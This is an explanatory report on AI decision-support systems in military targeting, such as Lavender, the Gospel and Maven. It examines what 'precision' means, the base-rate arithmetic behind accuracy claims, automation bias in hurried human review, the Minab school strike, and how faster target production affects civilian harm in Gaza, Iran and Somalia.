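# The illusion of precision in AI-enabled military targeting

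## What "precision" means and why critics call it an illusion

Since the late 2010s, some armed forces have used artificial intelligence to help choose whom and what to attack. Much of the software consists of AI decision support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions to people, who formally decide whether to attack. Israeli and American officials say that such tools make their operations more precise, and some say this makes civilians safer. Some lawyers, humanitarian workers and researchers call the precision an illusion.

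Much of the dispute arises because "precision" is used to mean three different things. Weapon precision is how close a munition lands to its aim point. Identification accuracy is how often the target is what the attacker believes it to be. The third meaning is low civilian harm, which depends on the size of the bomb and who lives nearby as well as on the aim. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, an American drone hit the car its operators intended to hit. They mistakenly believed it carried enemy fighters, and the strike, as Fox (2024) recounts, killed seven children. Even correct identification does not guarantee low civilian harm. In Gaza, according to press reports cited by L'Homme and Perez in *War in moderation*, the Israeli army considered about a hundred civilian deaths acceptable in order to kill one senior Hamas official.

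Perez and L'Homme, a researcher at Médecins Sans Frontières, complain that official language conflates these meanings. An American general called the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria the most precise in history, while independent monitors were recording large numbers of civilian deaths. Machine-learning researchers use "precision" in a further sense, to mean the share of people flagged by a system who are flagged correctly. Statisticians call this positive predictive value.

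### How a target is made

Armed forces divide the work of targeting in different ways. In a simplified version, sensors and informants supply data. Analysts or software detect something unusual in the data, identify who or what it is, and nominate that person or object as a target. A commander approves the attack, a crew carries it out, and someone assesses the damage afterwards.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an online explainer from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional case in which software is used in most of these steps. An army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, one of them a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going. A phone enters the area and sends a text in a regional dialect, which a program translates as containing the words "launching soon". Telecoms records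 tie the phone to a man of thirty called Christo. Another program scores residents from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven, based on his online contacts, six phone calls and three trips near a military base. The analyst on shift has three minutes to review all this, cannot read the original message, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Airwars wrote the story to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how much a person may take on trust before deciding.

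Real uses are spread almost as widely. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point to reported uses in drawing up and ranking target lists and in tracking targets during a mission. They also point to uses in assessing damage. They judge that using AI to set a campaign's overall aims is still more aspiration than fact.

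An autonomous weapon has a narrower function, which is to select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A false identification can therefore kill directly, whereas the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun note that changing modes can move a system from one category to the other. With the American Patriot air-defence missile, an operator engages the target in manual mode, and the system does so in "auto-fire" mode.

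The public argument is mostly about three systems. Intelligence officers told journalists that Lavender, an Israeli system, lists people as suspected militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it is only a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is Lavender's counterpart for buildings and other locations. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that it draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance data. Maven began as a Pentagon project to help analysts get through drone footage and grew into the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. US forces have reportedly used that system against Iran (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

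Military personnel must obey international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever targeting software they use. Hitting the aim point does not by itself satisfy IHL's rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires commanders to verify targets and take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

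### The case for AI precision

Guided bombs already land within metres of their aim point, so the serious case for AI is that it could help identify targets and estimate who is near them. An analyst deciding whether a man is a fighter may have more video, phone records and intercepted calls than anyone could review in time, and a tired analyst may miss the one item that shows he is a shopkeeper. Software can go through everything, compare sources and leave people to work on the doubtful cases. It can also help estimate how many civilians are in a target building. If this works, commanders cancel some attacks, choose a smaller weapon or a better hour for others, and fewer civilians die.

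The IDF makes this claim outright. Its tools, it told The Washington Post in a story that the NZ Herald carried, "have minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It also points to human control: an IDF spokesman whom SpaceWar quotes said that every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. Captain Timothy Hawkins of US Central Command described a similar division of labour in a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review reposted, with AI doing the initial screening and human analysts concentrating on verification. "These kinds of tools are very, very useful," David Deptula, a retired general who led American air operations over Afghanistan, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

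Scholars have made the argument with more qualifications. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the lawyer Peter Margulies lists cognitive flaws, weak procedures and training, and poor access to technology, including AI, as barriers to reducing civilian harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) accepts that AI may help soldiers tell lawful from unlawful targets, and asks for evidence of its effects in practice.

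Geairon (2026), who is also a critic, gives the most concrete example. *Deciding under algorithms* describes a hypothetical attack on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model, a commander knows that a blackout would hurt civilians but can say little about how long it would last or how far it would spread. Software that models the load on the grid could estimate the length of the outage, the districts affected and the consequences for water pumps and hospitals. The commander could use these estimates to judge proportionality, and would have less room to claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

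Not every official who praises AI promises this much. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited the campaign against Iran to "lethality, precision and rapid innovation" and emphasised that work that once took hours now takes seconds. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but did not say that AI had reduced civilian deaths. Deptula recalled that policy restrictions, not a lack of intelligence or technology, held back his planners in Afghanistan, which counts against the idea that better information is what is missing. Even with perfect information, strikes would carry "a non-zero risk to civilians", according to a paper by the research organisation CNA quoted in Nextgov's *Special operators hope AI can reduce civilian deaths in combat* (2024).

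### The critique in three steps

Doubts about precise warfare predate AI targeting software. Guided munitions made up roughly 8% of those used in the 1991 Gulf War, but they dominated the television footage, and the language of "surgical" strikes became common. Lucy Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) considers the Pentagon's new investment in Project Maven alongside mounting evidence against American claims of precision in counterterrorism. According to a reviewer for Intimacies of Remote Warfare, Suchman argues that no technical improvement can solve the problem of identifying targets by loosely defined criteria.

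Fox raises a related worry from military theory. In his "precision paradox," a strike hits its aim point but fails to achieve its purpose, so more strikes follow and civilian casualties accumulate. In March and April 2003, American forces targeted thirteen senior Iraqi leaders, killing none of them and more than a hundred civilian bystanders. Fox calls the paradox a heuristic and concedes that nobody can refight a battle with unguided bombs to test it.

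Critics of AI targeting argue that the software identifies people and objects less reliably than its promoters suggest. They also argue that it increases the number of targets and leaves less time to check each one. As a result, they say, total civilian harm can rise even if every munition lands where its crew aimed it.

Stewart and Hinds made an early version of this criticism in *Algorithms of war* (2023), a post on the Humanitarian Law & Policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where they worked as a military and a legal adviser. They granted that collecting information faster and more widely could help commanders spare civilians, but they saw several obstacles. Training data may be biased, or an enemy may have tampered with it. When one program feeds another, a small error in the first skews the second, and the source of the final mistake becomes almost impossible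 to find. People are an imperfect safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2003, Patriot batteries twice fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, and investigators found that one of the main failings was that crews had been trained to trust the software.

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) applies the point to the classification of people. A system that searches for associates of known commanders through connections and similarities can mark a person who merely went to the same school as a commander or shares an acquaintance with one. If fighters misuse one ambulance, the software may then treat all ambulances as legitimate targets. It also extrapolates from past behaviour, whereas the law requires a judgement based on the circumstances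 at the time of the attack.

Software can fail in these ways, but human analysts also make mistakes. Showing whether machines do worse or better would require error rates for both, which armed forces do not publish. Suchman argues in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries release the details outsiders would need to judge whether the systems are valid. The best-known figure, a misidentification rate of about 10% for Lavender, comes from press reports. This secrecy weakens the arguments of both critics and defenders, but it is a bigger problem for those who ask the public to believe the systems are precise.

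Stewart and Hinds's more distinctive argument is that defenders of AI oversimplify the benefits of speed. Soldiers who want to spare civilians often slow down on purpose, a technique known as tactical patience, and these defenders say that faster paperwork leaves more time for it. But observers can learn a neighbourhood's "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when, only by watching it in real time. The American commander responsible for the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians in all, said that his forces had lacked that time, and old footage would have been little help because the Taliban had just taken over the city. Staff also come to understand a situation by planning, and they miss that understanding when they receive a finished plan. Time also allows soldiers to give warnings or decide not to attack.

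Viveros Álvarez also raised the problem of scale. She fears that what she calls "mass production targeting" reduces human control to the press of a button. She argues that once a system supplies targets at an unprecedented rate, even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk. She offers no calculation for that figure, but her reasoning does not depend on it, because a longer target list contains more mistakes if the error rate stays constant.

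In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett ask why so many civilians still die if the systems are so precise. Part of their answer is that a strike counts as technically precise if it hits its intended target. The other part is "warification", their term for the process by which places, activities and technologies outside the traditional business of war become legitimate parts of it. A house that shelters civilians and suspected militants, or a vehicle that moves in an "anomalous" way, becomes a possible target because software has picked out a pattern. They write that the outcome is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

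Total civilian harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the average number of civilians harmed in each. Suppose ten attacks kill two civilians each, or twenty in total. If better software halves the average but the army attacks three times as often, thirty civilians die. An official who cites the lower average and a critic who cites the higher total can both be right. Sylvia (2025) judges that the IDF has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, but notes that outsiders have had no access to the systems.

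Dorsey and Moffett also cite some 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran, and they suggest that poor data may have contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab. The death toll is evidence against any claim that the war was clean, but it cannot show that AI made the war worse. Nobody knows whether commanders would have attempted the same campaign with slower methods, or how many people it would have killed. Dorsey and Moffett do not ask armed forces to give up AI altogether.

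Geairon extends the criticism to the estimates that make the software attractive. In wartime, people patch up power lines, and aid travels by informal routes that appear in no database. A model built on tidy data can miss the slow harm that follows when these arrangements collapse, or when a school closes because of a strike next door. A commander who conscientiously weighs civilian harm using the model may therefore still overlook this slower harm.

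### The position of the ICRC

Posts on the ICRC's blog give their authors' views, even when the authors work for the organisation. The ICRC sets out its own position in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and is more guarded there than many of the blog's contributors. It says decision support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly. It suggests uses such as tracking the presence of civilians and recognising protective emblems, and encourages planners to draw on open sources about who lives in a city.

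The ICRC's condition for using decision-support software is that the output must inform human judgement and never replace it. A person who launches an attack solely on the software's output has, in its view, become a rubber stamp. The submission also makes a practical objection, which the blog posts mention only briefly, that armies at war keep changing their behaviour to surprise each other, so training data can lose its value soon after the fighting starts. The ICRC therefore wants armed forces to confine each system to tasks and settings for which they have rigorously tested it, and to retest it when its use changes. It seeks limits and safeguards for decision support, and a binding prohibition on some autonomous weapons.

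The ICRC's undated page *Frequently asked questions* on military AI is darker in tone, warning that new technologies of warfare "often increase risks and cause significant harm" to civilians. But the ICRC does not go as far as some campaigners want. In Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place, arguing that imagined benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm they have already suffered.

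## Why a high accuracy figure can still mean many wrong targets

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told the reporters anonymously that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. How alarming that error rate is depends on which cases were counted.

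### How Lavender reportedly worked

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified characteristics these people shared and searched for them in everyone else. Nobody has published the full list of characteristics, but a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gives examples for a similar machine, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses often.

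Human Rights Watch (2024), citing a presentation by the unit's head of data science, says the method is probably "positive unlabeled learning". Ordinary classification software learns from examples of both groups, here confirmed fighters and confirmed civilians. With this method, the developers have examples only of confirmed fighters. Everyone else is an unsorted mixture of civilians and fighters whom intelligence has not yet found, which makes it hard to measure how often the software flags a civilian. Analysts can check the names the software produces, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in saying that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

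Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt the entire list, with a review of about 20 seconds per name.

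The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that the army has any AI system for identifying militants or predicting who is one. In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" for organising existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that an analyst may not treat someone as a target merely because he appears there.

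Much of this describes the rules, whereas the officers described what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict over whether software predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the data science chief, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial that software makes such predictions, unless he was talking about another tool.

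### What the 90% measures

The staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected. If the officers reported this correctly, the 90% is a positive predictive value, meaning that nine in ten people on the list were what the army took them to be. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 names would then be wrong, though this doesn't estimate how many people were killed.

"90% accurate" could also mean other things, and which meaning is intended matters a lot when the group an army is looking for is small. In an invented example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters, or 27,000. The quality of the list then depends mostly on how many of the other 970,000 people the software wrongly flags. If it flags 10% of them, 97,000 non-fighters join the list and only 22% of the flags are right. If it flags 1%, the share rises to 74%.

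| Non-fighters wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Non-fighters on the list | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 0.3% | 27,000 | 2,910 | 90% |

With the 10% error rate, the software still classifies 900,000 of the million people correctly: 27,000 fighters and 873,000 others. Its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though nearly four in five names on the list are wrong. A program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate by the same measure. The list contains so many errors because the base rate is low: only 3% of this population are fighters, so even a small percentage of everyone else is a large number of people. For the list to be 90% right, the software can wrongly flag only about three in every thousand non-fighters.

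None of this shows that most of the names on Lavender's list were wrong. If the sample was random and the checkers judged well, the 90% figure already accounts for the base rate. The arithmetic is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure unless the army or supplier giving it explains what it is a percentage of.

The reported 90% is itself uncertain. If the staff checked 300 names, the true figure could be between about 87% and 93% by chance alone, which means roughly 2,500 to 5,000 errors on a list of 37,000. How the staff decided who was a militant matters more than the sample size. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes.

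They were also checking for "affiliation" with Hamas, a movement that ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. The IDF says its analysts must apply a narrower test, under which a person must belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker might count as affiliated and still fail that test. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways. Suppose, as another invented figure, that one in ten of the names counted as correct belonged to civilians with some tie to Hamas. The list would then contain about 7,000 civilians instead of 3,700.

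The accuracy rate also depends on the threshold. Lowering it adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the share of errors normally rises. A senior officer, B., told +972 Magazine that on days when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started selecting police officers and civil defence personnel. A 90% accuracy rate measured at one threshold cannot be assumed for the names added at a lower one. The list peaked at 37,000 names, and the sample used to measure accuracy may have come from a shorter list, so 3,700 errors could be an underestimate.

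The army could bomb the wrong person even when it had the right name. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not reveal such a mistake.

B. nevertheless defended the system. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and angry, exhausted people do also pick wrong targets. But without something like Lavender, the army would probably have had a list far shorter than 37,000 names. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, according to B., and under the older procedure officers built cases against a few dozen senior ones.

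### When conditions change

A positive predictive value measured in one place and time may not hold in another. Suppose the software that wrongly flags only 0.3% of non-fighters screens another million people, of whom just 3,000 are fighters. It still catches 90% of the fighters, so it flags 2,700 of them, along with 2,991 other people. Fewer than half of the flags are right, although the software has not changed. This could happen in a district that most fighters have left.

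The software can also become less accurate during a war. The ICRC's warning about outdated training data concerned armies that change their tactics, but war changes how civilians behave too. In October 2023 the Israeli military ordered the population of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. Displaced families move repeatedly, and they lose phones or lend them to relatives. Sariel's book lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs of militancy. It is not public whether Lavender used these signs, or how heavily. If it did, the war would have made civilians look more like militants. In the invented example, if the share of non-fighters wrongly flagged rises from 0.3% to 1%, the share of the list that is correct falls from 90% to 74%.

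Keeping the database current, as the IDF says it does, would not fix this, because up-to-date records of a displaced man's movements would raise his score. The developers would have to retrain the software to reflect that moving house no longer indicates what it used to, and then test it again.

Estimates of who lives near a target can also go out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the code of its evacuation website. The population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, though the data resembled press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuation and planning attacks. The files also contained information on population movements, which the military may have used to correct the old figures.

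Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times offer a rare published comparison between image recognition software and people. Maven was roughly 60% correct in identifying objects, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data don't make clear whether 60% was the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its identifications that were right. They are also out of date, because the American military has since changed the system. But the drop shows how much one program's performance can vary with the weather, and an enemy can make conditions worse on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

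### The Minab school strike

Identification can fail before any software makes a prediction. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* puts the death toll at 165 or more, including parents.

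Ali and Stewart (2026) reported for Reuters that American forces had probably carried out the strike, and other evidence points to an American Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility and has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

The school had once been part of that base. Satellite images show the two in a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had a separate entrance. A union representative and former teacher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was one of more than thirty schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. The pupils were still civilians. The American target database had continued to list the site as a military facility.

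A Pentagon analyst had noted the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian military broadcaster Zvezda. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, likewise said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the change and that the findings never reached the database. Three of them said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. Analysts could not update everything before the attacks began.

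Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans for the strike on a school in Iran, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, though many people at first blamed AI. They say the base was a "deliberate target", which planners would have chosen in advance from a list the military had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

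The later reports partly support Albergotti, since they describe an old record and ignored warnings, not a model that mistook a school for a barracks. But his sources spoke in March, months before the accounts of those warnings appeared, and human error does not rule out faults in the software-driven process in which those people worked. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that a system like Maven processed the outdated entry without sufficient human review. Albergotti himself says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. It does this even when the database entry is wrong, and planners have fewer chances to ask how old the entry is. Minab is therefore better evidence that fast targeting depends on slow, routine record-keeping than that AI identifies buildings badly.

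All these explanations rest largely on anonymous sources. According to The New York Times (2026), the Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and officials examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published the results. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months.

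Meanwhile, US Central Command has expanded its use of AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before an attack.

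These checks might well have caught the fence and the second entrance at Minab. But if CNN's sources are right, the planners already had warnings and went ahead. More alerts could make this worse if most of them concern harmless discrepancies, because hurried staff would learn to click past them. Much depends on whether the new procedures require someone to resolve an alert before the strike. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's authoritative databases on its own.

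## How faster target production affects human checks and civilian harm

The Gospel marks buildings and other structures that it classes as serving a military purpose. Israel's targeting software can generate more targets in a day than human staff produce in a year, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* gives a lower rate of a year's worth of targets in a month, a twelvefold increase. The +972 claim resembles a remark by Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who told the news site Ynet in 2023 that his staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day, a roughly 700-fold increase. The army has not published counts that would show which figure is closer.

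A shortage of targets used to limit how long an air force could keep bombing. The Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day, according to reporting cited in Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army said it had struck 11,000 targets by 1 November, an average of 478 a day, according to Airwars.

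The Israeli military says its software lets analysts work through more intelligence more accurately, while officers still approve every target. Hamas had many military sites, and a faster search could well have found real ones. But an army normally strikes the most valuable targets it knows about first, so a system that keeps the target list full will tend to add targets of less military value, even though just as many civilians may live near them.

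### What a 20-second review can catch

Many officers reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each name from Lavender and checked only that the target was a man. That check catches women the software has listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who has borrowed a fighter's phone. The IDF says its rules require much more of an analyst.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Spending an hour on each would take that officer more than 18 years, but a hundred officers could finish in nine or ten weeks. The software therefore did not require such short reviews. They were a choice about staff and urgency, although the list would not have been that long without the software.

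Commanders also raised the number of bystanders they were willing to kill. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, The New York Times found that the limit for a strike rose from 10 civilians to 20, with more than 100 permitted case by case. These are upper limits, so multiplying them by the number of targets would overstate the deaths. +972 Magazine describes two other practices that would have brought actual deaths closer to the limit. The army used a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" to strike listed men at home, where their families were. It also dropped unguided bombs on people whom one officer called "garbage targets", to save the expensive guided ones. If that is right, the army also gave up weapon precision, the easiest kind for a modern force to achieve.

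Speed weakens review most obviously by leaving less time for it. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo leaves less room for reflection and that people may rely too much on the system. Hurried reviewers also have little chance to look for evidence against a target, and the files they receive contain mostly evidence for it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's expectations, then favours approval. A numerical score can strengthen the effect. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that turning a context-dependent judgement into a number and a threshold steers commanders towards the machine's choice.

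Reviewers may also be under pressure to approve targets. Lavender's users reported lowering the threshold on days when targets ran short, and an officer who rejects names on those days makes the shortage worse. The American military already knows about these problems. Mahanty (2024), in a keynote on AI and civilian harm, listed false positives and "excessive trust" among the ways such systems fail.

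Experiments support part of this account. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course might therefore make reviewers more prone to automation bias.

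The participants were not intelligence officers working on real cases. The robot's advice was also worthless by design, so following it was bound to do harm. Deferring to a system that is right nine times in ten might lead to better decisions than a tired analyst would make alone. But if reviewers mostly go along with the software, they also approve its mistakes, and their review adds little protection. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

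### The pace of the Iran campaign

Accounts of the 2026 war on Iran often cite "1,000 targets", but some mean targets struck and others mean targets generated by AI. The clearest figure is in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, which says American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel struck more than 750 others. Airwars conservatively estimates that the two countries together struck 1,000 a day over the first four days. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 a day. Their figure is for targets generated rather than struck, and it fits the first day poorly because CSIS says American forces were working from Central Command's long-standing target list. The software did reportedly add new targets. Truthout, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military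 used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and rank hundreds of targets.

The figure is also quoted as 1,000 an hour, which cannot be a count of strikes. Breaking Defense reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days". At 1,000 an hour, the campaign would have passed that total on its first day. The hourly figure probably comes from a goal that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps set before the war. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco described the goal as 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets.

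The figure of 13,000 targets is also uncertain. Foreign Policy in Focus, citing Reuters, gives 13,500 strikes, while Admiral Cooper of Central Command spoke of 13,629 munitions. One target can take several strikes, and one strike often involves several bombs, so such similar totals suggest that someone has confused the units.

Palantir, which supplies the software, says it raised the pace of strikes. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that the forces had managed more than twice as many strikes a day as in earlier conflicts of this scale. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley says commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to ordering the attack in one. Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give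 US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that a newer tool is meant to produce target options "within seconds".

It is less clear what the extra strikes achieved. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first attacks, Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

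Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. The Human Rights Activists News Agency counted 1,701, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026). These counts may not independently confirm each other, because the two organisations' records may overlap. They worked together on *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (HRA, CIVIC and Airwars, 2026), which gives at least 1,443 deaths by 23 March. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives a range of 1,030 to 2,362 and attributes the uncertainty partly to an internet blackout.

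The table compares Airwars' figures for these civilian deaths with the armies' own target counts, and neither side of the argument publicizes the result.

| Campaign | Targets declared | Civilian deaths | Deaths per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 | 11,000 | over 6,000 in the first month | about 0.55 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day, September 2024 | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 0.17 |
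| United States in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | at least 224 | about 0.22 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | over 200 | about 0.22 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | 13,000 (US only) | nearly 1,700 | under 0.13 |

The campaign in Iran was the largest of these but had the fewest recorded deaths per target. The last row omits Israel's targets but includes the deaths it caused, so the true ratio should be even lower. Undercounted deaths would raise the ratio, but even NIAC's highest estimate would give only 0.18. These ratios are too crude to show that AI saved civilians, since the campaigns differed in population density, choice of targets and rules, and several of them used AI. But they are evidence against the idea that a faster campaign must kill more civilians per strike. The high total in Iran was due more to the number of strikes than to the number of deaths per strike.

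A high daily civilian death toll is also possible without AI. Shoker and Dorsey cite a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day during the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, compared with about 42 a day in Iran, although ground troops were also fighting in Iraq.

### More strikes or deadlier strikes in Somalia

Somalia offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Maven's image recognition arrived at an American base there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. It published the results in November 2026 in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and, with The Intercept, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

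| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike rose, but the increase in strikes accounts for most of the 54 additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Calculated this way, the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the additional deaths and the higher rate for 19. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the higher rate is applied to the original 64 strikes first, it accounts for only 8 additional deaths, leaving 46 for the increase in strikes.

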